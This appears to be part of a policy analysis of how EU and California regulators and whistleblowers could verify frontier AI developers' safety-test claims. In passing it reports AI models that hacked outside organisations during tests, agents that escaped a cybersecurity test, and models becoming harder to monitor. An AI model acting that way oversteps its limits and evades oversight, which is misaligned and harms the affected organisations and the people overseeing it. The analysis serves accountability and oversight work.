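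It is less clear whether that ground covers a false statement in a Model Report, because signatories of the Code send these reports without a request under Article 91, and the clause most naturally refers to answers to requests. The Commission could argue that a false report also breaches the underlying duties in Article 55, but it would be simpler to formally request that the developer confirm the main facts in its report. Any false confirmation would then clearly fall within the clause.

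Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the violation to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

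### The first four months of enforcement

Accounts of the AI Office's first requests for information differ on their date and legal force. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq dates them to 29 August and describes them as legally binding.

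The later date can't be right, because a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests by 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The Act supports Mondaq on the legal force of these requests. Article 91 states that the developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. Neither article provides for optional requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also said that requests to model developers would become "mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe. The confusion probably comes from the rules for AI systems, the products built on models. Under those rules, the AI Office can send either a "simple" request, which a company may decline to answer, or a binding decision. A model developer that ignored a request titled "simple"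 might still cite the title to argue for a smaller fine.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq reports that these companies had not published the required summaries of their training data, and that a separate set of questions covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler likewise reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

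#### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their models hacked outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

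The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites the news site Rapporteur for these details.

The AI Office can check the answer to the question about numbers against another source, which is rarely possible. California's complaint mentions more than 80 incidents at OpenAI, while the company had made only 27 public. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the replies on 24 November. If OpenAI's reply had mentioned only the 27 public incidents, officials could have spotted the discrepancy by reading the complaint.

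The Commission's position on the Act's research exemption is that the rules don't apply during the test phase but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to an official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Under this position, the Commission could pursue the July attack on Hugging Face, but not a careless test that harmed nobody, unless the developer later released the model and relied on that test to meet its Article 55 duties.

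#### Reports of formal proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, although the decision could slip to January. Its sources asked not to be named because the information is confidential. A Commission spokesperson did not confirm the plan, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

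If that statement is complete, the AI Office had not yet demanded access to either company's models over the incidents. The July regulation lets it use its investigative powers to do so before formal proceedings begin. The Commission could open proceedings without having found a violation, and could close them without a fine.

Politics may affect how far the Commission goes. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that the proceedings could increase tensions. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, argued that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

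### Who would run the tests

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Its AI safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team 34. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

By a rough calculation, checking every new model for the Code's four main risks would leave the safety team little time to read Model Reports, follow up on incidents or advise on the Code. Suppose that ten developers each release three models a year, and that checking a model for one risk takes three people 20 business days, the period the Code suggests for a developer's own evaluation team. The checks would take 10 × 3 × 4 × 60 = 7,200 working days a year, out of about 8,400 for the whole team at 220 days per person.

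The AI Office will therefore have to choose which models to test. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

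Outside help could add to these resources. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and his subjects include model testing and evaluation. The office has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including evaluating agents. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission on cybersecurity.

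These arrangements don't show that the AI Office can already run a demanding test on its own. In November 2026, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their evaluation results and use of computing power. According to Uuk, they pointed out that the strictest duties still depend on what developers themselves declare.

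### What California's officials can compel

Under SB 53, OES can't require a developer to answer follow-up questions about its filings. In AGORA's copy of the act, a developer that learns more about an incident after its first report "may" file an amended one, but doesn't have to.

The Attorney General can demand more under powers that don't come from SB 53. His office can issue an investigative subpoena, as it did to OpenAI, and once it has filed a lawsuit, it can seek internal documents and question employees under oath. These powers are strong against a company he already suspects, but much less suited to routine checks.

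California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) and Attorney General can perform their basic duties under SB 53 without technical staff, and the section on OES's duties doesn't require it to employ anyone who can evaluate a model. It is unclear how many people at either office work on SB 53. The Attorney General could hire outside experts for a particular case, but they would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to test an unreleased model.

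#### The annual reports

SB 53 requires three annual reports. The Department of Technology must deliver its recommendations on the act's definitions by 1 January 2027. The duty to produce the other two begins on that date, so they may appear later in 2027.

| Office | Subject of the report | What it will omit |
|---|---|---|
| OES | Critical safety incidents that it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form | Developers' names, summaries about internal use, and anything that would compromise trade secrets or security |
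| Attorney General | Reports from covered employees, in anonymised and aggregated form | Identifying details, and any account of how a particular test was run |
| Department of Technology | Whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers | Individual developers' safety tests |

The report on incidents could be very short. OES decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the act's threshold, so the best-known incident of 2026 may not appear in it. OES will also find it difficult to keep developers anonymous because there are so few large ones. A sentence about hundreds of agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test would identify OpenAI, so OES might publish little more than a count.

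None of the three reports has to cover whether developers' transparency reports are accurate, so legislators could learn how many incidents OES reviewed without learning whether any developer had misdescribed a test.

### Which false statements officials could detect

Suppose that the invented developer decides to mislead its regulators and that no employee reports it. The table shows what officials could probably discover.

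| What the developer does | AI Office | California's officials |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that its test rules out a success rate of 20% or more | Can refute this from the number of tasks in the Model Report | Can refute it only if the developer publishes the number of tasks |
| Claims repeated attempts after making only one | Can ask for the test logs | Would need a subpoena |
| Claims to have tested the release version, but tested an older one | Can ask for logs and version records | Would need a subpoena |
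| Hides eight dropped tasks | Can ask for the original list, but has no obvious reason to suspect exclusions | Would need a subpoena, with no obvious reason to issue one |
| Hides a second test with a score of 30% | May find the same ability by testing the model | Would probably not find out |
| Claims to follow its framework when its system card shows otherwise | Can compare the documents | Can compare the documents |

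California's officials can catch contradictions between published documents, which is how the Midas Project found its case against OpenAI. They could also subpoena the logs, but would usually need a reason to open an investigation. The AI Office can request logs routinely.

Testing the model is a better way to find a hidden ability than to prove that someone lied about a test. Suppose that the AI Office gives the model 50 new tasks of the same kind, with one attempt at each. A common approximate test for whether two scores differ by more than chance is

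z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares solved, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks, and p̄ is the share solved in both tests together. A value above 1.96 counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The developer reported that the model solved six tasks out of 50. If it solved ten in the official test, its 20% score would breach the developer's own limit. Yet z would be only 1.09, so the difference from the developer's result could easily be due to chance. The model would have to solve at least 14 tasks, or 28%, for the difference to be statistically significant.

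Even 14 solved tasks wouldn't prove that the developer had made a false statement, because the officials might have written better prompts. Their result would be a good reason to demand stronger safeguards, but they would need the developer's original records to show that it had lied.

Those records come from the developer, which could delete the eight tasks from the list before handing it over. Articles 91 to 93 don't expressly let the AI Office search a model developer's premises or interview its engineers. According to Mondaq, the office has both powers over some AI systems, including those built by the underlying model's developer. It might be able to investigate a developer through its chatbot, but the inspection would have to concern the chatbot's compliance, and the missing tasks might be in another team's files.

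The Attorney General is in a stronger position to check whether the list is complete once he has sued, because a lawyer can then ask an engineer about it under oath. But he first needs grounds to sue, and the published 12% doesn't provide any.

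## Whistleblower protection for people who know how the tests were run

An employee can give the Attorney General grounds for an investigation and can tell the AI Office which records to request. The people who run a safety test know which tasks they dropped, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities and which results their managers left out of the system card. Some of this is never written down. For example, the logs might show one attempt per task, but only the staff would know that an engineer proposed ten and a manager refused because the release was a week away.

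*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, found that 66% to 75% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that whistleblower protections would effectively reduce systemic risk. The range was 62% to 87% for outside audits before release and 70% to 91% for incident reporting. The survey measured opinions, and the best evidence of results comes from finance. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to EU whistleblowing law for people who work in AI, note that the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has helped recover over $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010. But the SEC pays for successful tips, while SB 53 and the AI Office offer no such reward and so may attract fewer reports.

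### Two groups of employees in California

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code. They protect "covered employees" of frontier developers, defined in FindLaw's copy of the text as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for hazardous abilities would almost certainly qualify. It is less clear whether the definition covers an engineer who only maintains the test software and knows why some tasks crashed.

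*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a narrow and a broad reading of "covered employee". The narrow reading covers only members of a safety team, or even only those who deal with catastrophic risks, while the broad one could cover a large share of the company. The Labor Code counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it leads only to loss of property, so anyone who works on information security arguably addresses the risk of such an incident. (For incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, the theft must lead to death or injury.) LawAI expects that a court may have to settle the question.

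Employees outside this group can use section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which applies in every industry. The table compares the two sections, using AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the text of section 1102.5 in LegiScan's *Protected employee conduct* (2023).

| | Covered employees (section 1107.1) | All employees (section 1102.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | A violation of a state or federal statute, including SB 53, or of a local, state or federal rule |
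| Recipients outside the company | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry |
| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A person with authority over the employee, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
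| Required belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Trade secrets | No exception | The employer may still act against an employee who breaches their confidentiality |

The difference on trade secrets could matter a great deal for safety tests. A developer might argue that its list of hazardous tasks is a trade secret and that it dismissed an engineer for disclosing the list. Section 1102.5 doesn't prevent a dismissal for that reason. The engineer would be safer describing how the company ran the test without handing over the tasks. If the engineer reported that the model had one attempt at each task, the Attorney General would know what to ask for.

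Section 1102.5 has some protections that SB 53 doesn't repeat. An employer may not punish an employee for refusing to take part in a violation of the law, so a member of the evaluation team could refuse to write a sentence she believes is false. The employer also may not act against her because it suspects she is about to make a report. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, which is a gap that matters because both spouses often work in AI. Section 1102.5 partly fills it by protecting a relative who is also an employee, but only when the whistleblower's own report falls under that section.

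### When a weak test becomes reportable

SB 53 sets no standard for safety tests, so an employee who reports a careless test isn't necessarily reporting a violation. But the law bans false statements, so a company that misdescribes the test breaks state law. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe this has happened can tell the authorities. According to LawAI, SB 53 is the first law that lets employees correct what companies claim about their safety frameworks, "albeit only to government authorities".

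Suppose that an evaluator at the invented developer knows that the model had only one weak attempt at each of the 50 tasks, with plain prompts and no tools. Whether she can safely report this depends on what else is true:

- If the system card claims that the model failed "even after repeated attempts", the claim is false and she can report it.
- If the framework promises ten attempts per task, the company has broken its framework, which she can also report.
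- If the framework is vague and the card contains only the accurate figure of 12%, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the figure is misleading. A later trial in which the model solved most of the tasks within ten attempts would give her that. A general feeling that the team rushed the work might not.

A covered employee could instead report a danger to the public, without identifying any violation. But a weak test is evidence only that the company doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can calculate in advance whether the harm would be large enough to qualify. LawAI adds that the act doesn't cover an attack that a person orders a model to carry out, however large, unless the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction.

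If the evaluator had already told her manager in writing that the 12% came from one weak attempt per task, the company would find it much harder to rely on SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The manager might then correct the system card or repeat the test before anyone outside the company was involved.

### Reporting inside the company

Every large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers and violations anonymously. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. Directors could therefore learn about a weak test from an engineer's report even if the executive in charge had not mentioned it.

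On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, so at that time the duty to provide an anonymous reporting channel clearly applied to only one company. Smaller frontier developers don't have that duty, but they must not retaliate against covered employees and must tell them about their rights, for instance with a workplace notice or an annual letter.

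Anonymity may not protect someone on a small team. If four people ran the test, a message about the number of attempts probably came from one of them. LawAI notes that the act doesn't expressly forbid a company from looking for the author. The act also doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so the company's own lawyers could run the channel, although their duty is to the company.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a danger or a violation. But the new section protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her suspicion is sincere but poorly supported, she can properly report it anonymously and still have no claim under the section if the company identifies and punishes her.

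### Going to the authorities

An employee can go to the Attorney General without first reporting internally. His office runs a whistleblower hotline, which refers calls to the appropriate agency. The Attorney General can investigate and sue over a false statement or a developer's violation of its own framework. But if a report concerns only a danger, LawAI notes, he has no clear mandate to intervene, and no federal agency has established responsibility for such risks.

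SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and the Attorney General's annual summary must leave out anything that would compromise the employees' confidentiality. But the Attorney General may share the reports themselves with other parts of government, and LawAI found no general requirement that the authorities keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. For employees who aren't covered, even the exemption from public-records requests is uncertain, because it refers to reports made under the new chapter of the Labor Code.

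The list of recipients omits OES, even though OES receives developers' incident reports. A covered employee therefore can't report a danger to it under section 1107.1, but she could still report a violation to it under section 1102.5, since OES is a government agency. SB 53 also doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress.

Neither section protects an employee who talks to a journalist, even about an imminent danger. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the recipients it lists, but companies can still use confidentiality agreements against staff who contact the press. As a result, the public may never learn what an employee tells the Attorney General about a test.

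### Remedies for retaliation

Suppose the company dismisses the evaluator two weeks after her report and blames a reorganisation. Under section 1107.1, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, with "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A plausible story about a reorganisation would not meet this demanding standard without good records.

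A whistleblower can also ask a court for an injunction, which could keep her in her job while the case continues. The court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. When deciding on temporary relief, it must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak. According to FindLaw's text of the section, an appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

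California law also provides for reinstatement and lost wages when section 1102.5 protects the employee's conduct. If the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The text on LegiScan ties this presumption to the older chapter of the Labor Code and doesn't mention the chapter SB 53 added. An evaluator who reports a false statement can rely on both chapters, but one who reports only a danger may not get the presumption.

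The state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A company could be fined up to $1 million for misdescribing a test, 100 times the maximum penalty for dismissing the person who reported it. LawAI doesn't expect $10,000 to deter a large developer, though it acknowledges that a lawsuit by the employee might.

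### Testers who are not employees

An earlier version of SB 53 also protected contractors. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists their removal among the changes that supporters accepted, so a court is unlikely to conclude that the legislature left them out by mistake. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might still persuade a court that she is an employee.

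Excluding contractors weakens SB 53 in cases where outsiders know the most about the safety tests. Developers often hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The act requires large developers to report how far third parties were involved in their assessments, but it doesn't stop a developer from dropping an external evaluator for telling the Attorney General that the report is false.

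An evaluation company may not dismiss an employee for reporting a developer's violation of the law, because section 1102.5 covers such reports whether or not the employer committed the violation. But the developer could still end the evaluation company's contract or refuse it access to the next model, so an evaluation company that depends on a few developers has good reason to discourage its staff from reporting them. Section 1102.5 also binds certain businesses that obtain workers through a labour contractor, which might help agency staff who work inside an AI company.

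### Wider protection in the EU

Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU's Whistleblowing Directive (Directive 2019/1937) to reports of infringements of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, these reports come within the Directive's scope from 2 August 2026. EU rules on subjects such as product safety or data protection may have protected some reports made before then.

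Evaluators have more to report under the AI Act than under SB 53, because Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. Testing a model with one weak attempt per task could breach that duty even if the system card described the test accurately. Koivula and Koch give the similar example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity. They add that attempts to get around the purpose of a law also count as breaches. A whistleblower is protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and pointed to a breach, even if she was wrong.

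Koivula and Koch, however, consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The Commission's position that the Act doesn't apply during the test phase raises a similar doubt. An evaluator would have a stronger claim to protection once the company had released the model and relied on her test to meet its duties under Article 55.

The Directive protects people who learned about a breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also protects individuals who help with a report, and the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives if they might suffer retaliation. The employer has to show that any harmful treatment after a report was unrelated to it. Whistleblowers may disclose a trade secret if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

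#### Channels and going public

Organisations with at least 50 employees must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, keep the whistleblower's identity confidential and give feedback within three months. The whistleblower can instead report directly to a public authority, or use both channels at once.

Unlike California's law, the Directive sometimes protects people who go to the press or publish the information themselves. Koivula and Koch describe these situations:

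- The whistleblower has already reported the breach, but the company or authority did not respond appropriately within three months (six for an authority in exceptional cases), investigate properly or take sufficient action.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as physical harm or irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to expect retaliation if she reports to an authority, or collusion between the authority and the company.

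The company might already have replaced the model by the time the evaluator could safely talk to a journalist about a slow investigation. But her information would still help readers judge the company's later claims.

These rights also vary in strength by country, because each member state had to write the Directive into its own law. In 2024 the Commission found that several countries needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide in 2025, Ireland had not yet named an authority to receive reports about AI.

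#### The AI Office's anonymous tool

The AI Office launched its own reporting tool on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can anonymously submit a report and documents in any EU language. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. An official could ask the evaluator which log contains the missing tasks, then request that log from the company.

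*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports AI insiders, describes the channel's safeguards. Three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report on its investigation within three months, or six at most. AIWI praises the design but writes that it can't verify the protections in practice. AIWI also advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, and its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the guide to the Directive.

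The AI Office's other channels are less suitable for whistleblowers. Its general complaint tool doesn't cover model developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A separate channel covers those duties, but it is open only to companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, and neither channel is anonymous.

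#### Staff outside the EU

Most leading developers are based in the United States, so many of the people who run their tests work there. AIWI says that these employees can use the AI Office's tool but don't get the Directive's protection against retaliation. Their main defence is anonymity, which may fail for the same reason as it may in an internal channel. If only four people know a fact, a report of it can reveal who sent it.

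It isn't entirely clear whom the Directive covers. AIWI writes that it protects people whose contracts fall under EU law. Koivula and Koch agree that this covers someone working abroad under an EU employment contract, but they also include someone based in the EU under a non-EU contract. The two sources might therefore lead to different conclusions about an American evaluator temporarily posted to Paris, who would need a lawyer before making a report.

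For companies that have signed the Code of Practice, Measure 8.3 might help. It commits them to promoting a "healthy risk culture" among the people who manage systemic risks. Its examples of such a culture include:

- surveys in which staff anonymously say that they are comfortable raising concerns;
- internal channels that staff actually use, and reports that lead to action;
- a whistleblower policy that the company publishes or otherwise makes easy to find, and that it explains to workers every year;
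- no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they acquired while working for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe.

The last example has no geographical limit and isn't confined to employees, so it could cover a contractor in San Francisco. But these are only examples of indicators, and the measure doesn't give an individual the right to sue. If a signatory punished a Californian for contacting the AI Office, the office could treat this as evidence that the company had broken its commitment, but it couldn't reinstate her.

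### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to LawAI, it covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of significant harm to even one person, so an evaluator in New York can report a danger without estimating whether it would kill 50 people. Once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, evaluators will also be able to report breaches of its disclosure duties as violations of state law.

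Illinois's AI law, like California's, bans false statements, so an employee who reports a misleading system card in Illinois is also reporting a breach of state law. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects employees who report such breaches to government agencies. It is less clear whether an employee could safely approach the company's annual auditor, which is a private firm. That uncertainty could matter because an auditor who reads only the records the developer supplies may need an employee to point out what is missing.

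The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would specifically protect people in the industry, but in November 2025 AIWI still described it as "envisioned". Some employees may already have protection through the SEC's whistleblower programme if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. A false claim about a safety test might qualify if investors relied on it, for instance because a failed test would have delayed an important product. AIWI says that employees don't automatically lose this protection by reporting to the AI Office, but the SEC has a separate procedure. AIWI advises employees to consult a lawyer before they report.

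### Company policies and insiders' complaints

In June 2024, before any of these laws took effect, a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for more openness in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The California State Assembly cited the letter in its analysis of SB 1047. The letter helps explain why legislators acted, but it discusses the industry's duties and incentives in general, so readers can't use it to judge any particular test.

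In July 2024 Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. These clauses forbid departing employees from criticising the company, so a former evaluator who signed one might be sued for describing a careless test. Anthropic's decision removed that obstacle for its own staff, but former employees may still have a duty to keep technical details confidential.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes this decision and Anthropic's support for SB 53. It found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incident at the company between the institute's summer 2025 index and November 2025. That could mean employees had nothing serious to report, the company dealt with their concerns, or they were afraid to speak. Internal reports and reports to the authorities would also usually stay private, so the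 absence of public incidents is weak evidence about how a company treats its staff.

Some insiders say they didn't know where to take a concern. One employee of a frontier company told AIWI in a 2025 survey that a dedicated channel would be "extremely valuable" if staff could be certain using it was authorised. Another thought such a channel would make whistleblowing routine. These are two anonymous comments selected by an advocacy group, but they suggest clear instructions from employers may matter as well as legal rights.

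### One evaluator in San Francisco and one in Paris

Suppose the invented developer is a large frontier developer with offices in Paris and San Francisco. Two employees ran the test together, one in Paris with a French contract and one in San Francisco who is a covered employee. Both know that the model had one weak attempt at each of the 50 tasks. The company has released the model in both places, stating that it solved 12% of the tasks, below the limit of 20%.

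| Person or body she tells | San Francisco | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager or the internal channel | Protection if she has reasonable cause to believe that the 12% is misleading, that the company broke its framework or that there is a catastrophic danger | Protection if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the weak test breached the AI Act |
| A public authority at home | The Attorney General or a federal authority, on the same conditions | A French authority, on the same conditions |
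| The AI Office | Anonymous report possible, but no EU protection against retaliation | Anonymous report possible, with EU protection if the company identifies her |
| A journalist | No protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5 | Protection only in the situations that the Directive lists, such as after a report that led to no proper action |

In Paris, the evaluator can argue that the test was unlawful. If she isn't sure which French authority is responsible, she can ask the Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that supports whistleblowers and redirects complaints outside its remit. Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the AI Office opened its tool, expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. If she wants to stay anonymous, she can use the AI Office's tool and suggest that officials request the test logs.

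The evaluator in San Francisco has to connect the weak test to a false statement, a broken promise or a catastrophic danger. If the framework is vague and she has never seen the model score above 12%, her report may not be protected. She could improve her position by asking her manager to let her repeat the test with ten attempts per task. If the score rose above the limit and the company left the sentence on its website, she would have a strong reason to call the Attorney General.

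She could also contact the AI Office, but California law might not protect her for doing so. Section 1107.1 lists the Attorney General and federal authorities, not foreign regulators. Section 1102.5 refers to "a government or law enforcement agency", which might include a foreign one, but it protects her only if her information discloses a violation of American law. A report that the 12% figure was misleading might meet that condition, but a report that the test fell short of Article 55 would not.

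If both women were freelance contractors, the Directive would still protect the one in Paris, but neither California section would protect the one in San Francisco unless a court treated her as an employee.

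## Whether confidential access for regulators can replace public verification

Under the reporting laws, most information about safety tests goes to people who must keep it confidential. If officials could check everything reliably, the public might not need to. People could trust the hypothetical developer's 12% figure just as they trust a bridge without seeing the engineers' calculations.

### The case for confidentiality

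Some test material is dangerous to release. A record of the six hazardous tasks that the hypothetical model solved would contain six answers that experts had marked as correct. Someone trying to make a weapon would find that record more useful than the model alone, which gives both good and bad answers. Scores for each task would show which steps the model could be trusted with, and a detailed account of the elicitation could show how to get past its refusals.

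A Model Report also contains plans that rivals would like to see. Under the EU Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories outline the techniques they intend to use to develop the model over the next six months. They may also have to describe scaling laws (relationships such as the one between computing power and performance) that suggest new ways to improve a model. If the AI Office had to publish all this, some developers would write less or refuse to sign, and officials would receive less information.

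Confidentiality can also help companies report more honestly. Signatories must name the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would fail. An engineer writing for a few officials can admit that the case depends on a single filter. The company's lawyers would probably rewrite that sentence if it were going to appear in newspapers and lawsuits. California's suit against OpenAI already relies partly on the company's own disclosures, so the lawyers' caution would be reasonable. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives a similar reason for confidentiality, "trustful and constructive cooperation", although it means cooperation between authorities.

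Finally, a test can lose its value once its questions are public, because they may end up in a model's training data. Emmerson and colleagues leave the original versions of public tasks out of their scores for this reason. Suppose someone leaks ten tasks that the invented model couldn't solve, and the next model memorises the answers. Its score would rise from 12% to 32% without any gain in ability. If safety training instead taught the model to refuse the six tasks it could solve, its score would fall to zero even though it kept the ability. In either case, experts would have to write new tasks.

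Brundage and colleagues conclude that public transparency alone can't create well-founded trust in the most capable models, because many details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. This argument is convincing for hazardous answers, methods of defeating safeguards and commercial plans, but much less so for the number of tasks, attempts and exclusions, which would be of little help to attackers or competitors.

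### The rules that protect confidential records

Article 78 of the AI Act binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, according to Mishcon's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, a law firm's copy of the text. The article particularly protects trade secrets (including source code), investigations and audits, security interests, legal proceedings and classified information. It also limits what authorities collect and keep:

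- They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers.
- They must have adequate cybersecurity.
- They must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

The duty to delete reduces the damage from a theft, but it could also leave a researcher who gains access years later with incomplete records. Signatories of the Code keep their own evaluation records for at least ten years, so the developer might hold the only complete record of an old test.

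Article 78 doesn't affect officials' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so the Commission could warn the public about a model without publishing the test results behind the warning. A researcher could request a Model Report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

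A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for favouring companies. It claims that regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", while companies need little evidence to claim a trade secret. In Mishcon's copy of the article, however, that phrase limits what authorities may request, not what they may disclose. The complaint about trade secrets is stronger, because Article 78 contains no procedure for testing whether something is one. A developer could claim that the number of attempts per task is a trade secret. It could also argue that a request for its full test logs goes beyond what is strictly necessary.

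California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and reports from covered employees. The state constitution protects public access to officials' documents, so the legislature had to justify the restriction. In AGORA's copy of the act, the legislature says these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It doesn't mention trade secrets in this justification.

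The exemption is broader than that reason requires, because it covers whole documents. If a summary included the sentence "we tested our internal model on 50 tasks, with one attempt at each", OES could withhold that sentence even though it endangers nobody.

### The case against relying on regulators alone

Confidential checking depends on a few officials, and the AI Office's safety team can't repeat every test. Suppose three officials each have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a test, while 50 outside specialists, who see less of the record, each have a 5% chance. If they work independently, the chance that at least one person notices the flaw is 66% for the officials (1 − 0.7³) and 92% for the outsiders (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Specialists often miss the same flaws, so the real figures would be lower, but a large group can compensate for having less information.

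Officials also depend initially on what developers tell them. The November 2026 open letter that criticised this dependence also asked the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market, according to Uuk. Stronger enforcement would make confidential access more effective, but it would not give the public any more information.

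Scientists can't correct a test they never see. Emmerson and colleagues published their code and data so that others could add tests or change how the project assigns tests to risks. If the invented developer's scoring software marks correct answers as wrong, an official may eventually notice, but researchers at other companies may keep making the same mistake.

Nobody can easily check the regulator, either. If the AI Office accepted the 12% figure without calculating a confidence interval, the public would see only that the model stayed on the market, and might reasonably assume that officials had examined the test and found it adequate.

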